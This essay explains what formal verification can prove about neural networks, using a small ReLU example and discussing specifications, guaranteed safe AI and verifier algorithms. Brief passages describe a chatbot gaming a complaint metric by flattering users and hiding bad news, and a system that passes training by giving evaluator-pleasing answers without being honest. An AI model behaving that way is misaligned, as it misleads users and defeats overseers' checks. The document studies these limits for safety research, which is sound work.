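# What verifying a safety property of a learned model can establish, and whether unverifiable safety claims are meaningful

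## What a safety claim about a learned model says

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters, often billions of numbers, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training automatically adjusts these parameters until the model's outputs on many examples are close to the desired ones. Image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are learned models. Because nobody wrote the function line by line, nobody can simply read off what it will do on an input outside those examples.

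Engineers, companies and regulators nevertheless make safety claims about such models. They claim, for example, that altering a few pixels will not make a sign detector misread a stop sign, or that a chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent. These claims usually cover inputs that nobody has tried. Computer scientists try to prove them mathematically in a field called neural network verification, named after the most common type of learned model. In the 1920s and 1930s, members of the Vienna Circle, a group of empiricist philosophers and scientists, held that a factual statement has meaning only if experience could verify it. On their view, a safety claim that nobody can check is not only a technical problem but might also be meaningless.

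### The form of the claim

After training, the parameters no longer change, so the model is a fixed function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on the verification of deployed networks, writes this function as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a list of constant real numbers. Further training produces a different function, and a claim about the old function does not carry over to the new one.

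A safety claim needs two more ingredients. The input domain D is the set of inputs that the claim covers. The specification S is a condition on inputs and outputs that fixes which behaviour counts as safe. The universal safety claim is then:

for every x in D, S holds of x and f(x).

Researchers use this form with small changes of notation. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the problem as checking whether every input that meets a condition Φ gives an output that meets a condition Ψ. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the equivalent formula ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the wording "for any input x, the neural network produces an output that ...", and adds that such properties concern the network's inputs and outputs, not how it arrives at its answer.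 A verifier is a program that takes a model and a specification and tries to determine whether the claim is true. If the claim is false, the best evidence it can return is a counterexample, an input in D on which S fails.

The form can also cover conditions that compare two inputs. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives the example of a loan model that is fair if two applicants who differ only in features such as gender get the same decision. This condition fits the form if x stands for a pair of applicants.

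### A running example

Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Many neural networks consist of nothing but this operation, multiplication by constants, and addition. A very small one is

f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

Training is unlikely to produce such round numbers, but nothing below depends on where they came from. Suppose x is a sensor reading and the output is the distance, in metres, that a robot keeps from the nearest person. The safety claim is that the output is at least 0.4 for every x from 0 to 1.

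The claim is true. Up to x = 0.5, the last term is zero, so f(x) = 1 + x. After that, f(x) = 1 + x − (2x − 1) = 2 − x. The output rises from 1 to 1.5 and falls back to 1, so it stays well above 0.4.

Now take a slightly larger network:

g(x) = f(x) − 2000·[ReLU(x − 0.700) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.701) + ReLU(x − 0.702)].

The bracket is zero up to x = 0.700, rises to 0.001 at x = 0.701, and returns to zero at x = 0.702. It stays at zero after that because the slopes 1, −2 and 1 add up to zero. The factor 2000 turns the 0.001 into 2, so g equals f except for a notch 0.002 wide and about 2 deep.

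A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 gets the same outputs from both networks, rising from 1 to 1.5 and falling back to 1 in steps of 0.1, because none of these inputs lies inside the notch. But at 0.701, f(0.701) = 1.299, while g(0.701) = 1.299 − 2 = −0.701, which means the robot has hit somebody. Testing at every hundredth would also miss the notch. Testing at every thousandth would find it, but could miss a narrower one. For any finite list of tests, some network matches f on every test and violates the specification somewhere between two tested inputs.

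Networks that look right on a few inputs and go wrong elsewhere are easy to find, so g is not just a trick. Bollig gives an example with two inputs, three hidden units and weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and reports its output at three points: 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). From these points, it seems to return roughly the larger of its two inputs. At (−5, −5), however, all three hidden units are at zero and the output is 0.07 rather than about −5. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two large networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing cannot give sufficient assurance of safety for widely deployed general systems.

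### Truth, checking and meaning

Suppose the tester has run g only on the eleven inputs. The claim that g keeps the gap at 0.4 or more is false, and it was false before the tester began. But the tester has no evidence that it is false and a little evidence that it is true. Whether the claim is true is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can find out.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap complained that people often confuse truth with confirmation, his term for evidence that supports a statement to some degree without settling it. He points out in *Truth and Confirmation* that a statement is always confirmed as of some date, because the evidence can grow or shrink, while truth has no date. For example, "The substance in this vessel is alcohol" and "It is true that the substance in this vessel is alcohol" have the same content, but "X knows that the substance in this vessel is alcohol"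 has a different content because it is also about X. Similarly, "g meets its specification" is about g alone, so how carefully anyone tests g has no effect on whether the statement is true. Carnap also rejected the principle that a term is inadmissible if nobody can ever decide with absolute certainty whether it applies. Under that principle, chemists would have to give up the word "alcohol", since later evidence could in theory overturn any test of a liquid.

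Whether the claim means anything is a further question, and it seems to come before the other two, since a person has to understand a sentence before investigating whether it is true. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) first separates the question of what a sentence means from the question of how to find out whether it is true, then connects them. He argues that if we knew what it would be to find a sentence true, we would know what it means, and so a sentence has meaning only if such a finding is possible. If he is right, the difficulty of checking a safety claim is not merely a practical problem, because a claim that could not possibly be checked would have no factual content.

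The claim about f and g does not have this problem. An input from 0 to 1 with an output below 0.4 would refute it, and a few lines of arithmetic settled it for both networks. Larger models are harder to check, and with looser claims it is less clear what would refute them.

### What is special about an untested input

The parameters of a fixed, deterministic program g already determine its output on inputs that nobody has tried. Anyone who has g can enter 0.701 and read the output, and doing so doesn't change the program, whereas a crash test wrecks the car. An untried input therefore differs from an unobserved event such as yesterday's unrecorded rainfall, which no one can go back and measure.

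A universal safety claim is about all of a model's inputs rather than its runs, and an example of Carnap's shows why the difference matters. Suppose we define "soluble in water" as "whenever it is in water, it dissolves". A wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever having been in water then counts as soluble, which is absurd, because it never failed to dissolve in water. A safety claim about past runs would have the same defect, since "whenever anyone has run this model, the output was safe" is true of a model that nobody has ever run. The universal claim avoids this defect because the value of g at 0.701 is −0.701 even if no one ever enters that number, and g, unlike the match, can still be tested.

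If any single output is available on demand, part of the difficulty must come from making a claim about every output. Carnap observed that nobody can completely verify a law of physics, even if each instance is verifiable, because the law covers infinitely many instances and we can make only finitely many observations. There are also infinitely many numbers from 0 to 1, but a computer stores only finitely many of them, about 1.07 billion in the common 32-bit format, and it could run f on them all. The formula for f also allowed an argument about all the real numbers at once, which a list of observations of nature never does.

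Larger models have too many possible inputs to test them all. There are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens, and many prompts are far longer. Establishing a claim about all of these inputs requires a proof, because testing can cover only a sample of them.

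The remaining difficulty is judging the output. For f, we only have to compare the output with 0.4. For an animal classifier, Bollig remarks that it is hard even to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that if we could, we would probably not need the network. A language model may return a long computer program, and an expert might need days to tell whether it is safe to run.

### Random sampling

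Most deployed language models can return different text for the same prompt. As Hydari and Iqbal describe it, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, may then use a pseudo-random number generator to draw the next token at random. The process repeats with the new token added to the text. One different draw early on can lead to a different answer or, in a system that takes actions, a different action.

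There are two ways to restore the form of the claim. One is to count the state r of the random generator as part of the input. As Hydari and Iqbal note, the output is determined once r, the model's parameters, the preceding text, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are fixed. The claim then becomes that, for every x in D and every r, S holds of x and f(x, r). This is often too strict to be true. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. In exact arithmetic, a decoder that draws from the whole vocabulary with ideal randomness can therefore produce any text, including harmful text.

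The other way is to treat the probability distribution itself as the model's output and specify that, for every x in D, the probability of an unsafe text is at most p. A single run is then no longer enough to show whether the claim holds for even one input. If a model gives an unsafe answer to some prompt once in 1,000 runs on average, a tester who runs that prompt 100 times will see no unsafe answer about nine times out of ten.

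Even when sampling is switched off, so that the decoder always takes the most probable token, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to the way servers process several users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers. This can alter the result slightly and occasionally change which token is chosen. Exactly the same batch gives exactly the same result, so the system is still a function, but its inputs include other users' requests, which the user cannot see. Agents, meaning systems in which a model calls tools and acts on what they return, have other such inputs, including live databases and the time of day. A claim about an agent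 has to cover these inputs or hold them fixed.

### Four kinds of claim

The claim about f concerns every input in a bounded set. So does the standard robustness claim about image classifiers, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* states with the condition ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. The label must stay the same as long as no pixel differs from its value in a reference picture x₀ by more than ε. The set is bounded because the number of pixels is fixed and each has a limited range. Capping prompts at 1,000 tokens also makes the set of prompts bounded, though still enormous.

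Other claims cover inputs of any length, such as the claim that no conversation will get a chatbot to reveal a password. Length matters when a model carries information from one step to the next. For example, a model might read a string of 0s and 1s, starting with a stored value of 1, subtracting 0.001 for each 1 it reads, and outputting the stored value at the end. The claim that its output is always at least 0.4 holds for every string of up to 600 symbols but fails for a string of 601 ones, where the output is 0.399. Checking every string up to length 600 would find no fault, and for any longer cut-off, some model of this kind would fail only on strings beyond it.

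A claim about a failure rate allows exceptions and states how frequent they can be. It also has to specify how the inputs are distributed. The output of g drops below 0.4 only when x is between roughly 0.70045 and 0.70155, so if x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, g fails with a probability of about 0.0011. The claim that g fails on fewer than 1 percent of inputs drawn in this way is therefore true, although the universal claim about g is false. But the same network would fail most of the time in a robot whose sensor reads 0.701 for most of the day.

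"The model is honest" is a claim about a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. Its example is an AI weather reporter that works from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. If the wind gauge has jammed and the system believes the reading, its answer "no wind" is honest but wrong. A specification on x and f(x) can cover wrong answers if someone knows the weather, but beliefs appear in neither x nor f(x). It seems that two systems could give the same answer to every question while only one of them believed its answers.

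Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. A system that gives whatever answers its human evaluators would rate as true can do just as well in training. Testing has the same limitation, because the two systems differ only on questions whose answers the evaluators cannot check.

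Philosophers disagree about what a dispositional claim means, even when it isn't about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simplest account, that a thing has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass packed well enough not to break when struck is a counterexample, because it is still fragile. Similarly, if a filter removes every lie from a chatbot's output, users never receive a lie, but the model is no more honest.

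David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that the thing must do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This makes the claim similar to one about a failure rate, and g, which keeps its distance on 99.89 percent of the interval, could well count as disposed to keep it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is very hard to make sense of proportions among infinitely many cases, some of which ought to weigh more than others. A proper failure-rate claim also requires a stated distribution and threshold, and people who call a model honest usually state neither.

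## What has to be specified before a safety claim can be true or false

Even simpler words than "honest" can leave a safety claim incomplete. Suppose an engineer says that the robot controlled by f "keeps a safe distance". The output of f always lies between 1 and 1.5 metres, so the claim is true if a safe distance is 0.4 metres and false if it is 1.2 metres. More evidence about f would not settle the claim, because the engineer has not said what "safe" means.

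Suppose a chatbot holds a twelve-character password, and its maker claims that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens will get the chatbot to print it. Assume also that the same prompt always gets the same answer. There are far too many prompts to try, and perhaps nobody will ever find a proof. Still, the claim is definite, because it is false if any of those prompts gets the chatbot to print the password and true otherwise. More testing might help the maker, but it can't help the engineer, whose claim is indefinite even though the network is easy to check.

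### Three specifications

"Output at least 0.4" compares two numbers, and everyone who reads the output will get the same result.

For a model that writes computer programs, a specification might be that the program never calls a function named delete_file. Whoever writes the specification has to state whether it concerns the program's text or what the program does when it runs. A program's text can contain a call that never runs because it depends on a condition that is never true. Another program might assemble the function's name from fragments while it runs, and so call the function even though a search of the text wouldn't find the name. The specification also has to include which inputs the program may receive. It is then definite, though it may still be very hard to check. For example, a program could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and call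 delete_file only if it finds one. Ruling out the call would require proving the conjecture, but it is clear that making the call would violate the specification.

"The answer does no harm" is much less definite. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and notes that whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. Suppose a chatbot tells a user with a headache to take two paracetamol tablets. This is fine for most people, but dangerous for someone who has already taken far too many that day. If the user doesn't mention the earlier tablets, the prompt and the answer are the same in both cases. Harm therefore depends on the state of the world, w, in which somebody acts on the answer, as well as on x and f(x).

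Whether a safety claim is true may depend partly on future events. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same assistance could now help someone do harm.

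Suppose a user takes a chatbot's advice to leave a secure job, then earns less for the next ten years but enjoys life more. Two people could know everything about those ten years and still disagree about whether the advice did harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because in some cases it is controversial whether a person has suffered harm at all.

Replacing harm with something measurable, such as the number of complaints from users, makes the claim definite but turns it into a claim about complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A chatbot trained to reduce complaints may flatter its users and leave out bad news. The other remedy they consider is to require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes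 to be harmful, but this has the same problem as a claim about honesty, because the chatbot's beliefs do not appear in its output.

### Manheim's argument

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, David Manheim argued in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that most talk of safe language models lacks a standard the models could fail. Verifying a system, he says, means making sure it meets its requirements, so there must be requirements and the system must be able to fail them. A metal rod, for example, is rated for a certain load, time and temperature range, and it fails if it bends too far under that load. Language models have no such rating, because nobody has written down what they must and must not do, or where people can and cannot use them. Manheim concludes that until there is a standard, verifying a model's safety is "meaningless", and that a model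 released without one is unsafe.

These two conclusions do not fit together well. If "safe" has no content without a standard, then neither does "unsafe", so nobody can truthfully call the model unsafe. Perhaps Manheim means that people should treat such a model as unsafe, which is sensible advice but does not describe the model.

The title is also false if taken literally. The network f cannot produce an output below 0.4, which is why it is safe by that standard. Manheim's argument requires only the weaker condition that somebody can describe what a failure would be, whether or not the system can fail that way.

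Several commenters objected. One imagined two identical rods in two identical cars, with a safety standard for rods in only one case, and argued that the cars are equally safe, although it would be foolish to use the rod without a standard. They added that meeting a standard shows that a rod is safe only if the standard is reasonable, which people have to judge informally at some point. Another commenter pointed out that there is no standard for grizzly bears either, yet people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe. They added that something can be safe or unsafe without our knowing.

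Manheim agreed, and suggested expanding the title to state that nobody can claim a system is safe in some specific way unless they can also say what would make it unsafe in that way. He compared the bare word "safe" to the invented word "qwrgz": if someone calls a thing qwrgz, the only possible response is to ask what they mean. The commenter replied that people do share a rough idea of safety, since almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99 percent of life on Earth. Manheim accepted this as an informal but concrete way of being unsafe. He objected to people who call a model safe merely because nobody has convinced them that it will hurt anyone.

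The remaining argument is sound but much more modest. A safety claim has to rule out some failure, but a rough description of that failure is enough, and no industry standard is needed. This condition is weaker than the Vienna Circle's demand that experience could verify a statement, because nobody has to be able to check whether the failure will occur. Testing is also possible without a standard. As another commenter said, testers can recognise some kinds of dangerous behaviour when they see them, so if they try hard to provoke such behaviour and fail, that is some evidence that it is difficult to provoke.

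Another comment was that, with some exotic exceptions, models are unsafe only in how they are applied. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, similarly argues that people treat AI as a whole system when it is only a component of one (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The rod, for example, may be strong enough for a shelf but too weak for a bridge. But a claim about a component can still be definite if it names the use, as in "This rod carries 200 kilograms at 20 degrees," which is a claim about the rod alone.

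### Judging a system by its results

Großmann argues against using whether a system does damage to decide whether it is aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. He says people use "misaligned" to mean either that a system has departed from a stated target, such as its user's instructions, or that its behaviour has had harmful results. Either can be true without the other, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

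People who infer misalignment from results often say that the harm was unintended. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "what was intended" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or whatever the user would have approved of. Unless someone specifies the intention independently of the outcome, almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards and blamed on misalignment. It is then hard to say what would show that a system was not misaligned.

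Großmann's example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Suppose an AI system had invented it in 2000. The system might well have been aligned, judged by what people knew and wanted at the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would be misaligned under a standard based on eventual results, even though neither the system nor what it did in 2000 had changed. The standard also has no time limit, so the verdict could change between 2020 and 2030, and again by 2100.

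A time limit would remove part of the problem. "Accidents caused by systems built on this design will kill fewer than 1,000 people by 2050" is fairly definite, given a rule for attributing deaths, even though nobody in 2000 could have checked it. But it is a forecast, and its truth would show little about whether the system did what its makers wanted. To assess that, Großmann recommends the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and so by a target fixed in advance.

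He then argues that human values are not a single target, because they differ between people, conflict and change, and AI systems may change them too. Even a narrow aim such as removing bias involves disputed choices. Großmann cites a method for removing bias from the numerical representations of words that language software uses. It removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so its designers had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. He concludes that alignment is "fundamentally underspecified".

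The conclusion holds for the word "aligned" when no target is given. But a claim can be definite once somebody has chosen a target, and Großmann allows that people can specify targets for narrow tasks. For example, two people may disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss abortion but agree that it does refuse.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to make claims about a system's effects precise enough to prove. They called it guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

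- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally by means of a proof that others can check

If W is the world model, the claim becomes that for every x in D, every outcome W allows after the output f(x) meets the specification. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

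So far, the output of the robot's controller f has been the distance the robot keeps, but a real person moves. Suppose the robot sets its distance to f(x), which is never less than 1 metre. In the world model, nobody approaches the robot faster than 1.5 metres per second, and the robot reacts within 0.4 seconds and then backs away at least as fast as the person approaches. Before it reacts, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 metres, so the real gap never falls below 0.4 metres. This proof is valid, but its premise about approach speed is false if a child runs at the robot at 3 metres per second. The child then covers the metre in a third of a second and can hit the robot before it reacts.

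A world model supplies the facts that the claim "the answer does no harm" leaves unspecified, but it doesn't determine which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. They also suggest that a specification could refer to how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. But somebody would have to choose the group, and its members might disagree.

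### Is the proof only as good as the world model?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so any guarantee concerns a simplified picture of the world. Its main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but the guarantee did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, so even a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80 percent.

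Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people asked directly what might go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this, answering that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is useful only if someone has good grounds for the value of ε, which is what Hatfield-Dodds is asking for.

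*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, adds that a world model can be true without being exact. The model of the robot predicts only that nobody approaches faster than a certain speed, not where anyone will walk. The defence also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. This would help if the monitor detected the running child five metres away, but not if it detected the child only one metre away.

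The defenders' other reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This does not make the assumptions true, but it lets people argue about them one at a time. "The robot is safe" becomes two definite claims. One is a mathematical claim about f and W, which a proof can settle. The other is the factual claim that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second, which has to be checked by observation.

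How much of the world a model has to describe depends on the safety claim. Dickson says that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating whole human bodies for years. A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked for something narrower, machines for making DNA that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Their paper does propose this, but it also makes a broader proposal, an AI system that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. Checking a sequence against a fixed list requires almost no modeling of biology, but a sequence that is not on the list may still be dangerous.

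*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach but concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable, because natural language is such an open domain. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains instead.

### The programme in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

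The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay for specialised ones. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers in time has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and other verified designs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million. It has cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

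ARIA's stated reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, but the change also brings the programme closer to claims whose terms are easy to specify. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. For software, this can be a claim like "the program never calls delete_file".

AI can now do much of the proving, but a human still has to get the specification right. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes a method in which a human writes the specification and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The success rate in his group's tests ranged from 27 to 82 percent, depending on the programming language. A proof checker of about 300 lines can confirm the result, so nobody has to trust the AI system or read the proof. Ammann observes that as machines do more of the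 proving, the result depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which reflect choices about acceptable risk that the people affected may not share.

### A test for whether a claim is definite

A safety claim is not definite if two people could disagree about whether it holds even when they know all the facts, including every output of the model and everything that follows from it, and make no mistakes in reasoning.

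The facts have to be stated without the disputed word. Even if harm is objective, and a person who knew all the facts would also know which answers were harmful, that doesn't help two people who disagree about the user who left a secure job. The test also assumes that there is a fact about every run of a program, even one that never ends. Some philosophers would dispute this.

The claim that f never goes below 0.4 is specific enough to be true or false. So is the claim that a program never calls delete_file, once the person making the claim has said what counts as a call. "The robot keeps a safe distance" is not specific enough until someone names the distance. "The answer does no harm" is too vague to be true or false for the user who changed jobs, but it is false for one who dies after following a chatbot's advice to drink bleach, so a vague word can still give a definite claim in a clear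 case. "The system that invented the Transformer was aligned" is not specific enough unless the speaker says what the system was aligned with and as of when.

A claim can be specified well enough to be true or false even if people disagree about whether the specification is a good one. One person may think that 0.4 metres is far too close and another that it is plenty, but they will agree that f never goes below it. It also doesn't matter if nobody could ever collect all the facts. No one will see the chatbot's answer to every prompt of 1,000 tokens, but two people who had seen them all could not disagree about whether the password appeared in any of them.

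## What a formal proof about a neural network establishes

A few lines of algebra proved that f is at least 0.4 for every x from 0 to 1. Doing this by hand is impractical for a network with thousands of ReLUs, so verifiers automate a similar calculation. A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" when the claim is false, and complete if it returns "holds" whenever the claim is true.

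### Calculating with intervals

The interval [a, b] is the set of all numbers from a to b. Interval arithmetic passes an interval through the network instead of a single number. If u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d], then u + v lies in [a + c, b + d], and u − v lies in [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying an interval by a positive constant multiplies both ends by that constant. The ReLU of [a, b] runs from ReLU(a) to ReLU(b), because a larger input never gives a smaller output. These rules hold for every number in the interval, so a few calculations can cover infinitely many inputs.

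For f on the domain [0, 1], the calculation is:

- x lies in [0, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]
- 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(2x − 1) lies in [0, 1]
- 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) lies in [1 + 0 − 1, 1 + 1 − 0], which is [0, 2]

The output is certainly between 0 and 2, but this doesn't rule out an output of 0.3, so the verifier must return "unknown". The true range is [1, 1.5]. The bounds are loose because the calculation doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x. An output of 0 would require ReLU(x) = 0, which happens only at x = 0, and ReLU(2x − 1) = 1, which happens only at x = 1.

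Splitting the domain at 0.5 solves the problem. On [0, 0.5], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 0.5] and ReLU(2x − 1) is 0, so f lies in [1, 1.5]. On [0.5, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0.5, 1] and ReLU(2x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so f lies in [0.5, 2]. Both lower bounds are above 0.4 and the two halves cover the domain, so the claim holds. The two halves and their bounds form a certificate, which is finite evidence that a program can check. Anyone can redo the arithmetic without knowing why the verifier split at 0.5.

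Interval arithmetic with halving is sound but not complete, so it cannot prove every true claim. For example, f is also at least 1 everywhere on [0, 1], but on the last piece, [1 − h, 1], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − h. This is below 1 no matter how small h is, so the verifier could keep splitting forever.

For g, the network with the notch, interval arithmetic on [0, 1] gives the useless bounds [−1196, 1198]. But the verifier can split the domain at the points where the ReLUs switch on, which are 0.5, 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702. On each piece g is a straight line, so its lowest value is at one end, and the verifier only has to check the endpoints. At 0.701 the output is −0.701. The verifier returns "violated" with 0.701 as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running g once.

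The proof about f covers only the domain [0, 1]. For every x above 0.5, f(x) = 2 − x, so the output reaches 0.4 at x = 1.6 and keeps falling. If the sensor reads 1.7, the robot keeps a distance of only 0.3 metres, and the proof is still correct. Finding out whether such a reading is possible requires examining the sensor.

### Bounds that keep track of x

Linear bound propagation loses less information because it bounds each ReLU with straight lines in x. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) is x. The graph of ReLU(2x − 1) is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises to 1 at x = 1, so it never goes above the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). So ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x, and f(x) ≥ 1 + x − x = 1. The x terms cancel, which gives the exact lower bound without any splitting.

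For an upper bound on f, the verifier needs a line that stays below ReLU(2x − 1). The line α(2x − 1) works for any α from 0 to 1, and gives

f(x) ≤ 1 + x − α(2x − 1) = 1 + α + (1 − 2α)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, this only shows that f is at most 2. With α = 0.5, the x disappears and the bound is 1.5, which is exact. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust α to find the tightest one.

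Such adjustable slopes are the α in α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it works. It first tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly changing them a little in the direction that improves the bound. If the bound is still too loose, it uses branch and bound:

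1. Choose a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and treat "on" and "off" as two separate cases.
2. Calculate new bounds for each case.
3. Drop every case in which the bounds prove the claim, and split the remaining ones again.

The β refers to a way of including each case's assumption, such as 2x − 1 ≥ 0, in the linear bounds. The verifier returns "holds" when no cases are left.

SuperSimple, an entrant in the competition designed without branch and bound, shows how much the splitting contributes. It only searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds. On a set of networks for preventing aircraft collisions, it proved 54 claims, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

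### Solvers and the number of cases

Another approach turns the question into constraints for a solver. Each ReLU with input z and output y must satisfy either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. The verifier adds the domain and the negation of the claim as constraints, then checks whether any x satisfies them all.

A counterexample for f would be an input in [0, 1] with an output below 0.4. If 2x − 1 ≤ 0, the output is 1 + x, which is below 0.4 only when x is below −0.6. If 2x − 1 ≥ 0, the output is 2 − x, which is below 0.4 only when x is above 1.6. Neither is possible on [0, 1], so the claim holds.

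Guy Katz and colleagues built the best-known early solver of this kind, Reluplex, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

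The number of possible cases makes verification difficult for both solvers and branch and bound. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, though often most of them are impossible. For example, g has five ReLUs and so 32 combinations, but only five occur on [0, 1].

In other networks the number of cases does double. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function t(x) = 2(f(x) − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. Feeding t(x) into a second copy of t gives a graph with two peaks and four pieces, a third copy gives eight pieces, and k copies give 2ᵏ. In each copy, ReLU(x) is always on because its input is never negative, so each copy adds only one ReLU that switches, and that ReLU doubles the number of pieces. With 300 copies, the graph has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ pieces. Bounds can sometimes deal with many pieces at once, but the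 general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

Verifiers work in practice because many ReLUs are stable, which means they stay on or stay off throughout the domain and need no splitting. A program called ReluSplitter makes some of a network's stable ReLUs unstable without changing the function the network computes. The same properties still hold, but they are harder to prove. On 120 problems that included such rewritten networks, SuperSimple solved 52 and α,β-CROWN solved all 120.

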